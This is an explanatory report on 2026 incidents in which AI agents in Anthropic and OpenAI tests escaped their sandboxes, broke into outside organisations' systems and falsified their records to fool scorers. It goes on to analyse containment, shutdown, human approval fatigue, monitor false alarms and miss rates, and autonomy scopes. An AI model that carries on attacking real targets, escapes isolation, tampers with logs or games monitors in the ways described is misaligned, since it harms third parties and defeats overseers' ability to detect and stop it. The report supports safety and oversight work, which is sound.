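After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to find secret information on another machine. Their prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, had left the models connected to the internet.

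In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

| Model | Runs | What followed | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Took credentials and user data from a company and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
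| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into third parties' systems | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

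Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to run these evaluations without internet access by default and to verify the isolation before each one. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look elsewhere when a task is impossible. In Anthropic's own tests, a new classifier blocks attempts to leave the environment, ends the run and alerts a person.

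Anthropic also now advises writing boundaries in prompts as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that the agent has no access. If such a claim is false, an agent that believes it may mistake real systems for simulated ones.

Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that four organisations have reported agents leaving their tests and compromising outside systems. One of them, Meta, learned of its case from a testing partner.

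### Were these ordinary configuration errors?

Several specialists reject the idea that the agents went rogue. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the Hugging Face case was not a matter of "running amok", and Oli Buckley takes a similar view in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*. A speaker quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Anthropic's agents had just done what people told them to do. On this view, Anthropic's incidents were ordinary configuration errors, and the remedy is to configure the tests correctly. Anthropic itself took a similar position in July, calling the incidents closer to a "harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure.

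An open connection does nothing until something uses it. An ordinary program that can't find its target reports an error and stops, but a persistent agent looks for another way. Anthropic's cases fit this description fairly well. Opus 4.7 turned to the real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target, and the internal model searched the internet after it failed to reach its own target. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it could not abort its task. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

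However, the cases can't show how much persistence contributed, because Anthropic did not compare these runs with shorter ones and the agents had instructions to attack something. The six runs in the July review amount to about one in 23,500, but that doesn't measure how often agents misuse an open connection, because the review missed some runs with internet access and many of the runs it covered may have had no open connection.

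Anthropic's September assessment weakens the objection more. The company withdrew its earlier interpretation, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, however, attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued in most of the repeat runs, so its restraint may have been luck.

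In a simulated exercise modelled on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models were correct in this exercise when they described their surroundings as simulated.

The objection is therefore largely right about the remedy for these incidents. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But a configuration error doesn't explain why a model carried on after recognising that its target was real. It also doesn't explain the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and they got past the barrier. So far, Anthropic's findings are only its own account, but METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. METR's November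 report on the company is separate from that work, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

### How the properties combine

In the Hugging Face incident, agents worked for days, shared their discoveries and gained access to the internet. Imagining the incident without each of these gives some idea of what it contributed, but the reasoning that follows is counterfactual and isn't evidence.

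A four-hour limit on each run would probably not have stopped the cheating, because METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had a general way to cheat on the test within that time. The attack on Hugging Face probably would not have happened in the same way, because it began about three days after the agents started using their message board. But new agents could have used the board to continue where earlier ones had stopped. The limit would have worked much better if OpenAI had also cleared the shared storage between runs.

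A single persistent agent might still have escaped without cooperation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on earlier signs that its models were breaking out of test environments, and Anthropic's incidents each involved one agent acting alone. But the attack would probably have been far smaller without cooperation, because hundreds of agents joined only after one had found a way in and others had passed it on.

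If the barrier to the internet had held, the agents could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have cheated, used the message board and attacked systems inside the company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that they also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. Network isolation would have protected outsiders more reliably than the other two changes, but it would have left much of OpenAI's own problem unsolved. This agrees with the company's conclusion, reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

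A simple model shows why the properties are more dangerous together. Let each of N agents have a chance h per day of finding a route to an outside system, and let them work for T days. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, about N × h × T agents will find a route. If they share, one discovery is enough for all of them, and the expected number that can get out is:

N × [1 − (1 − h)ᴺᵀ]

The table gives the results for 1,200 agents when h is one in 10,000.

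| | One day | Five days |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.12 agents | 0.6 agents |
| Sharing | 136 agents | 541 agents |

Here the longer run multiplies the expected number by four or five, and sharing multiplies it by roughly a thousand. If the network barrier has no weakness, h is zero and so is every number in the table. The model assumes that discoveries are independent and that every agent learns of them in time, so it can't reproduce the real incident.

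### Designing for containment

Denying network access by default means opening only the connections that a task needs. The alternative, a list of forbidden sites, protects only against dangers that someone anticipated. For cyber evaluations, Anthropic recommends allowing a single outside connection, to the model, and keeping the keys for that connection out of the agent's environment.

Default limits are useful only if agents can't get around them. Anthropic asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI plans regular automated security testing and tighter network protections, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Harvard researcher says security specialists had long called for stronger sandboxes. The researcher's group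 published work in 2025 on hardware and software that would make sandboxes harder to escape.

Agents that don't need to cooperate should have separate storage and credentials, and should not share writable services. When agents do need to share information, a narrow channel is safer than an open folder. The invoice agent could send the expenses agent a supplier number and a date in fixed fields, which would leave little room for instructions or stolen data. But fixed fields would also have blocked the useful note about the bank's date format.

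The software that enforces an agent's limits has to sit outside the agent, as Brooker says of containment in general. In Karliner's example, an agent that reconciles invoices may read financial records and propose corrections, but its tools and credentials prevent it from changing a supplier's bank details without separate authorisation.

Time limits reduce the number of attempts an agent can make. An eight-hour limit would have cut short all of the Anthropic runs, although some of the harm might have happened by then. The limit also has to apply to the whole task, not just to each process, because an agent that is restarted every eight hours with the same notes and credentials can effectively continue without stopping.

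### Shutdown that reaches every copy

Stopping a group of agents is harder than stopping one, and a single agent may have started others, scheduled a job for the next morning or passed on its credentials. If a shutdown command reaches each agent with probability r, and failures are independent, it reaches all N agents with probability rᴺ. With r = 0.999 and N = 1,200, this is only about 30%, so the command will usually leave at least one agent running. If the agents share their notes, a remaining agent may be able to continue the others' work.

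Cutting off something that every agent needs is more reliable. An agent has to call its model before each decision, so a developer that hosts the model can halt all the agents at once by refusing their calls. This does not work if someone else has a copy of the weights, which is why a lasting escape would be much harder to end than the breaches that have happened.

Refusing the calls also doesn't stop what the agents have already started. The software that Mythos 5 published remained available for about an hour and ran on other people's computers without further decisions by the model. A full shutdown therefore has to revoke credentials, cancel scheduled jobs and hold back queued outputs such as the Friday payment file. Karliner advises companies to test these procedures before relying on them. He also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI has told lawmakers it is developing automated shutdown.

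Stopping everything at once can itself cause damage. If the invoice agent has sent a payment but not yet recorded it, the next run may send it again. Companies can reduce this risk by having the payment system reject duplicates, but they have to build that in before the emergency.

### What containment costs

Lampson did not expect every program to work under confinement. An invoice agent without network access can't check a payment with the bank. With a list of approved sites it can do its routine work, but it will fail when a new supplier publishes its invoices on a site that isn't listed. Separate storage makes agents repeat one another's work, and time limits interrupt the long tasks that buyers value most. Tests run in sealed environments are also less realistic.

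Research has also slowed. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments. Some of those environments were still closed at the end of August. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features, as part of a security effort that began in April, before these incidents came to light. OpenAI reported considerable engineering costs and research delays after the Hugging Face incident, according to Karliner, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

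Part of this cost came from adding containment late, and a developer that had built it in from the start might have paid less. Karliner acknowledges that nobody knows what preventing the Hugging Face incident would have cost, so companies can't yet compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the response.

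## Oversight: noticing, understanding and stopping

A sandbox that lets an agent pay suppliers also lets it pay the wrong ones. To catch mistakes inside the limits that containment sets, people have to notice that something is wrong, understand it and stop it. Each task takes time, so oversight prevents a harm only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to stop < time until the harm is done

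Suppose the invoice agent enters a wrong bank account for a supplier at 10:00, and the bank sends the day's payments at 16:00. If an alert reaches the bookkeeper at 10:30 and she needs an hour to check the account against the contract, she can cancel the payment at 11:30. If the bank sends payments immediately, the money will already have been sent when the alert reaches her.

| | Noticing | Understanding | Stopping in time |
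|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | One bad action sits among thousands of good ones | The reason for an action may lie hours back in the run | The run continues overnight, when nobody is on duty |
| Cooperation | Each agent's part can look normal | No single agent's record contains the whole story | Other agents carry on with the work |
| Permission | An action within the agent's access sets off no access alarm | The reviewer has to know what the user actually authorised | Payments and emails take effect at once |

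In practice, incidents have been noticed late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the company learned of it a week after the attack ended. It found the June Medicare incident in August, while going through old records. These delays fit Verma's argument that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

Understanding can be slow even for experts. In the messages from the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues kept finding the word "PHASEONE" and took it for a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually that of the agent that had organised much of the work. They were reading the messages after the event, had analysis tools and could question OpenAI's staff. A supervisor who received an alert during the attack would have had far less time.

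### How many reviewers it takes

A company can have people approve every action, approve only certain kinds of action, answer alerts from a monitor or review the work afterwards. The number of full-time reviewers it needs is:

reviewers = N × a × r × m / 60

Here N is the number of agents, a is the number of actions each takes per hour, r is the share of actions referred to a person and m is the minutes a person spends on each referral. If 100 agents each take 60 actions an hour and 5% of those actions need a minute of a person's time, the 300 referrals an hour would occupy five reviewers. Approving every action would occupy 100 reviewers, one for each agent.

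Five reviewers is a minimum, because reviewers with no slack can't clear the backlog after a busy spell. If the agents work day and night, keeping five on duty takes 21 people working 40-hour weeks. A minute may be enough to compare a payment with an invoice, but it's rarely enough to work out why an agent wants to do something unusual.

The table compares the four methods for these 100 agents. It assumes that the monitor raises alerts on about 1% of actions, that reviewers afterwards read a random 1% of them, and that each check takes a minute.

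| Method | Reviewers needed | Can it prevent harm? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 100 | Yes | Attention fades |
| Approval of selected actions | 5 | Yes, for the selected kinds | Other actions go ahead unchecked |
| Automated monitoring | 1 | Yes, if it holds the action or someone responds in time | False alarms and misses |
| Review afterwards | 1 | Only by improving later runs | The action has already taken effect |

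### Approval fatigue

When people have to approve every action, they stop reading the requests, which weakens what is in theory the most protective arrangement. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they do object when asked about the direction of the work.

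Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated classifier that judges each action in place of the user blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught just six commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

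Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one such command, so the two rates come from different people, and the later group may include more people who click quickly. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic was studying its own product to support a decision to make the classifier the default. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these limitations are unlikely to explain all of it, but it applies only to commands that were obviously dangerous.

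Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Without an automated check, these users would probably have no check at all.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), interprets the move away from approvals more favourably. New users used full automatic approval in Claude Code in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when necessary.

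However, most of these interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more steering. The experiment with dangerous commands tested only approval, so it doesn't show whether watching an agent is a good replacement for approving its actions.

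Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people took part in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Code written faster than people can review it

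A company can also let the agent work alone and check the finished product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company that tried this at scale. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of them.

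The company roughly met its goal after ten months. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

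The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so the number receiving a comment still rose by about two thirds. The number merged without one roughly quadrupled. Most of the reviewers' additional work was approving pull requests without comment.

The company's figures showed no clear damage. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller increases in output and less pressure on reviewers.

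Overload may not be the only reason reviewers become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who reviewed such code repeatedly. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical code change did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period. Some of the increase in approvals may reflect justified trust, since reviewers learn what an agent does well. But reviewers who comment less also have fewer chances to discover that their trust has become misplaced.

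### Monitors and false alarms

Automated monitors don't get tired, but harmful actions are so rare that a good monitor's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, s the share of harmful actions the monitor catches and e the share of harmless actions it wrongly flags. The chance that an alert is real is:

P(harmful | alert) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)e)

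Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 100 is for a harmful action.

The monitor is still very useful. The 100 agents would set off about 60 alerts an hour, which one reviewer could handle, and those alerts would include 99% of the harmful actions. If she instead checked 60 actions an hour at random, she would see only 1% of the harmful ones. But she would still have to recognise the one real alert among a hundred. If she did no better than Anthropic's testers, she would stop only about 13% of all harmful actions. She might do better because she would know that each action had been flagged as suspicious, but a long series of false alarms could teach her to ignore the alerts.

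Delay matters too. If nobody answers an alert for ten minutes, an agent that takes one action a minute takes ten more actions. If the problem involves all 100 agents, they take 1,000.

Real monitors make more mistakes than the one in this example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results for an early version of its classifier, which checks actions in two stages.

| | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
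|---|---|---|
| Quick first check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| With a slower second check of whatever the first one flags | 0.4% | 17% |

The second check removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions the first had rightly caught. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Asking an agent to tidy up a piece of work, for instance, doesn't give it permission to permanently overwrite the work's history.

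Anthropic's Claude Code reduces the reviewer's load by not sending most alerts to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless run of 2,000 actions would be wrongly blocked about eight times. If each block ended the run, almost no run of that length would finish, but in Claude Code the agent only has to try again. Since a persistent agent can also learn from refusals, it goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

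Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users choose their own mode and may use each for different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. The figures also don't measure how often ordinary sessions cause harm, because they cover only flagged ones.

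### Why a monitor has to read the whole run

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up over several. In the earlier example, an agent was refused a €350 payment and split it into four, so a check on each payment would find an amount below the €100 limit. Only someone who knew about the refusal and added up the payments that followed would see the problem.

OpenAI built its trajectory monitor for sequences like this. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. When it pauses a session, the user inspects what happened and either ends the work or lets it continue.

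Reading whole runs takes much more computation than checking single actions. If a monitor rereads the whole run after each of 2,000 steps, it reads about two million steps. If it rereads only after every 50 steps, the total falls to 41,000, but the agent can take 49 steps before the next check. The monitor could work from a summary, but a summary can omit the refusal needed to understand the later payments. A reasonable compromise is to check risky single actions immediately and the whole run at intervals.

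The evidence that OpenAI's monitor works comes mainly from a few imperfect replays of earlier misbehaviour. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If a monitor caught nine of ten unwanted actions, for example, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. OpenAI also designed the safeguards in response to such incidents, so the replays are better evidence of how the safeguards handle known failures than of how they would handle new ones.

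An AI agent can fail in new ways when its setting changes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small office shop that Anthropic had Claude run, which lost money. The shop did much better in Anthropic's own offices with better oversight tools and a second agent as chief executive. The same system then lost over $1,000 at The Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

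A developer can also give a model and its monitor the same blind spot. Chen and colleagues observe in their survey of long tasks that a pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as tasks get longer, so researchers increasingly score intermediate steps, in both training and evaluation. They warn that the two sets of scores may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If so, a model could learn to produce steps that only look like progress, and a monitor with the same assumptions would approve them.

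When several agents work together, monitoring also needs to track where each one's instructions came from. If one agent in Claude Code gives a task to another, the task appears where a user's request would, so a check on the second agent alone would classify it as authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the first agent assigns it, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first. This covers handovers arranged by the harness, but not cooperation that agents start themselves through a shared folder or message board.

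### Can reviewers trust the records?

Monitoring and later review both depend on an accurate record of what the agent did. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified parts of their records, and many more showed interest in doing so. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents clearly wanted to tamper with their records, or around half by some looser counts. Whenever the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But human reviewers read the same records, so the tampering could also mislead them.

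The investigators' automated search missed at least one case they knew about, and they could not rule out more careful falsifications than the small tests they found. Keeping records where agents can't reach them protects entries from later changes, but doesn't help if an entry was false when the system recorded it. For important actions, reviewers still need independent evidence, such as the bank's own statement.

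Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which can reveal intentions that their actions do not. In OpenAI's earlier incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was trying to get around a scanner. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also wrote about deceiving the scorer and did little to disguise it. The investigators don't know why, but they suggest that it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on what models write in their reasoning, so the models had not learned to treat it as something a scorer would check. If that's right, reviewers' ability to read intentions depends partly on how developers train models, and a change in training could remove it.

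Reasoning can also mislead, as Anthropic found when it had to withdraw its first explanation of its own incidents. Its classifier for Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so that the agent can't argue for approval. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of unauthorised actions. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

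Anthropic considers monitoring a model's actions and monitoring its reasoning complementary. Monitoring actions can catch a model that hides its intentions, while monitoring reasoning can catch one whose actions look harmless. Using both helps more when they rarely fail on the same cases.

### Kill switches, rollbacks and the cost of oversight

Even a well-informed overseer may be unable to stop an agent or undo its work. Gardhouse and colleagues give two reasons. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but people often can't specify those events in advance for an agent in unfamiliar situations. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once an agent has done something irreversible.

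The first point applies most strongly to switches that trigger automatically. A person, or a monitor that reads whole runs, can pause an agent for a reason nobody wrote down beforehand, if they notice it in time. The second point depends partly on how a company sets up the work. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but restoring Friday's ledger would remove every correct entry people had made since, along with the agent's wrong ones. A company can give itself some time to cancel payments by holding them until the end of the day, though they then go out a little later.

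Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine the ability to work alone that buyers want from agents. In the earlier example, whether this is true depends on how many actions a person checks. Suppose an hour of the agent's work saves a person 30 minutes. At 60 actions an hour and a minute per approval, checking every action takes an hour, so the company loses 30 minutes overall. Checking 5% of actions takes three minutes, so the company keeps 27 of the 30 minutes saved, or 90%.

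That calculation counts only the reviewers' time, but the agent also has to wait for their answers. A run of 2,000 actions at one a minute lasts about 33 hours. If 100 of those actions need approval and the reviewer answers within a minute, the run takes less than two hours longer. If each answer takes an hour because the reviewer is in a meeting or asleep, the run takes 100 hours longer. Selective approval therefore preserves most of the value only if few actions need approval or reviewers answer quickly.

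An agent can ask fewer questions by asking only about actions that people can't undo. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. For the 100 agents, that would mean 48 approvals an hour, less than one reviewer's workload. But this estimate also came from Claude, and almost half the actions were in software work, where mistakes are easier to reverse. An agent that pays bills would need approval more often. Reversible actions can also add up to something irreversible, so a monitor still needs to look at the whole run.

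Claude Code's classifier follows a similar principle. It does not check actions that only read files, or edits to a project's own files, because users can review and reverse those edits. It checks everything else. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted this mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been more productive anyway, and someone has to review the additional pull requests. Anthropic still recommends that users check the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

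Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It prefers to ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. Its own experiment supports the objection to mandatory approval, since most of the testers formally approved a dangerous command. But it is harder to establish whether someone could intervene effectively than whether they approved an action. A company could test this as Anthropic did, by occasionally placing a harmless imitation of a dangerous request among the real ones and recording how many reviewers catch it and how quickly.

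## Deployment scope as distinct from model capability

An agent's deployment scope includes its approval rules, its tools, its data and how long it runs. A company can set these separately for each job it gives a model.

### One model in three scopes

Suppose a company uses the same model for three jobs in its finance department.

| | Drafting a report | Making capped payments | Running for a month |
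|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The bookkeeper | The bookkeeper | Anyone in the department |
| Tools | Reads files and writes one document | Prepares payments of up to €500 each and €20,000 a month | Command line, email, ledger and bank |
| Data | A copy of April's accounts | The live ledger | All finance records and the agent's own notes |
| Duration | An hour | A working day | 30 days, with standing credentials |
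| Other agents | None | None | May start others |
| Environment | A machine with no network connection | A connection to the ledger and the bank | The company network and the internet |
| Approvals | None until the report is finished | The bookkeeper releases each payment | None for routine work |

In the drafting job, the agent can't move any money. Its worst mistake is a wrong report, which does damage only if someone acts on it. In the payment job it can lose at most €20,000 a month, and only on payments that the bookkeeper releases. The month-long job has no such limit, since the agent could spend whatever is in the bank account and make commitments to suppliers by email.

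The right to start other agents also lets the scope grow during the run. If every agent may start one more each day, one agent becomes 1,024 in ten days, compared with 11 if only the original agent may do so.

The model's absolute capabilities are the same in all three jobs, but its contextual capabilities differ. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, defines absolute capabilities as everything a system could do if it had any resources it needed, and contextual capabilities as what it can do now with the resources it has. For example, a trained model in storage has the absolute capability to converse, but it can't converse until someone loads it onto a computer.

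*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) uses "capability" for something closer to scope, namely the actions a system can take by itself with the tools and resources available to it. By that definition, the drafting agent would gain a capability when the company connected it to the bank. The paper defines capabilities by actions because many tools do the same thing and one tool can do many things, so a list of actions is a better guide to risk than a list of tools. But a reader who moves between the two usages could conclude that a model has become more able when somebody has only given it access to another system.

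Scopes also can't always be ranked from narrow to wide. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, counts one grant of authority as no wider than another only if it is no more permissive in any dimension. By that test, both the drafting job and the payment job are narrower than the month-long one. But an agent that may read every finance record for a month is neither narrower nor wider than one that may make a single payment today, so any scale that reduces scope to one number leaves something out.

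### Autonomy as a design decision

The best-known autonomy scale covers only how much the user takes part. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They argue that this is a decision separate from the agent's capability. Their example is an agent asked for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States. They keep the model, tools, environment and request the same and change only the user's role.

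| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Directs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edits the plan and takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks for advice | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login or a decision | Approves or rejects particular actions |
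| 5 | Observer | Produces the finished report alone | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off |

The five versions are sketches of possible designs, not test results, but they support the claim that developers can choose how independently an agent works separately from how capable it is. For example, developers can require a capable agent to consult its user before every action, and they can safely let a weak one work alone on a simple task.

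Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent with only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it can run all day without supervision. Reid and colleagues similarly separate an agent's autonomy from its action space, meaning the tools, permissions and systems available to it. The distinction helps explain why nobody has to approve anything while the drafting agent works. According to *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), high autonomy can be viable even under strict rules if the agent can't alter any system of record, meaning the files an organisation treats as authoritative.

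How independent an agent's autonomy level is of its capability depends on what enforces the level. If the harness stops every payment until the bookkeeper releases it, the model's judgement makes no difference. But if the model decides which payments are important enough to mention, the same "approver" level depends on its ability to recognise a consequential action. Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also ask how developers could detect a misaligned agent that gradually persuades an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Such an agent would nominally operate at the approver level, but in practice it would be close to the observer level.

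Under a proposed system of autonomy certificates, an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it if any of them changed. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it with no help from a user. If it fell short of a required success rate, they would repeat the test, increasing the user's involvement each time, until it passed.

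That test could conflate the autonomy a developer allows with the model's capability, which it is meant to separate. An agent may fail without help because its developer made it stop and ask, or because it isn't capable enough to finish. In the second case, a better model would pass with less help, so the agent's measured autonomy would rise even though nobody had decided to raise it.

### Allowed autonomy and capability levels

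*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises scales modelled on the levels of automated driving because they often combine what a system can do with what it may do. It uses two scales instead, one for each. The framework comes from the oil company ExxonMobil, which added it to an existing process for reviewing AI projects.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
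|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone calls it | Does one limited task on request |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help with decisions | Gives advice that people carry out |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a defined task | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo or limit the effects |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps |
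| 5 | Runs whole operations and adapts | Makes decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

The capability level is an upper bound on the allowed level:

A ≤ C

Reviewers first assess what the system can do. They then consider the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would be accountable. Based on these answers, they choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the project needs a redesign.

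One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in a large data platform that includes live readings from drilling sensors. A supervising agent passes each request to four specialised agents. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", the system locates a gap, works out the cause and starts a job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability C4, but the company runs it at A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce unnoticed errors or waste computing power, so a person approves consequential repairs and can intervene. The company could instead run the system at A2, where it would only recommend repairs, and would not need to reassess its capability.

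A second system helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 and runs at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a wrong decision about equipment is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well.

These cases show that a large company can set permission below capability on purpose. They don't show how much harm this prevented, because Zheng and colleagues report no error rates at either level. The first case also deserves some caution because it depends on the company's view that repairs are reversible, and a silent error stays in the data until someone finds it.

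Each of the four specialised agents in the data system is only at C3, but the system reaches C4 because the supervisor combines their work. Zheng and colleagues sensibly conclude that reviewers should rate the whole system. But the number of agents is part of deployment scope, so a company that widens the scope by connecting more agents may also raise the capability level that was supposed to limit that scope.

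The case for two scales draws on a comparison with employees in ordinary organisations, who may be able to do something alone but still need permission. Shajari warns that the comparison is limited because professional obligations and the fear of losing a job also restrain employees. Companies can build some of these restraints into software, for example by requiring a second approval, but others have no obvious equivalent. An agent with the same formal authority as an employee may therefore have more freedom in practice.

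### A ceiling that good performance can't raise

Choosing an allowed level is a decision made before the agent starts. Conditions change while it works, so Shajari proposes a system that adjusts the agent's authority but keeps it within a ceiling. The principal, meaning the person or organisation that grants the authority, declares that ceiling. The rule is:

current authority ⪯ declared ceiling

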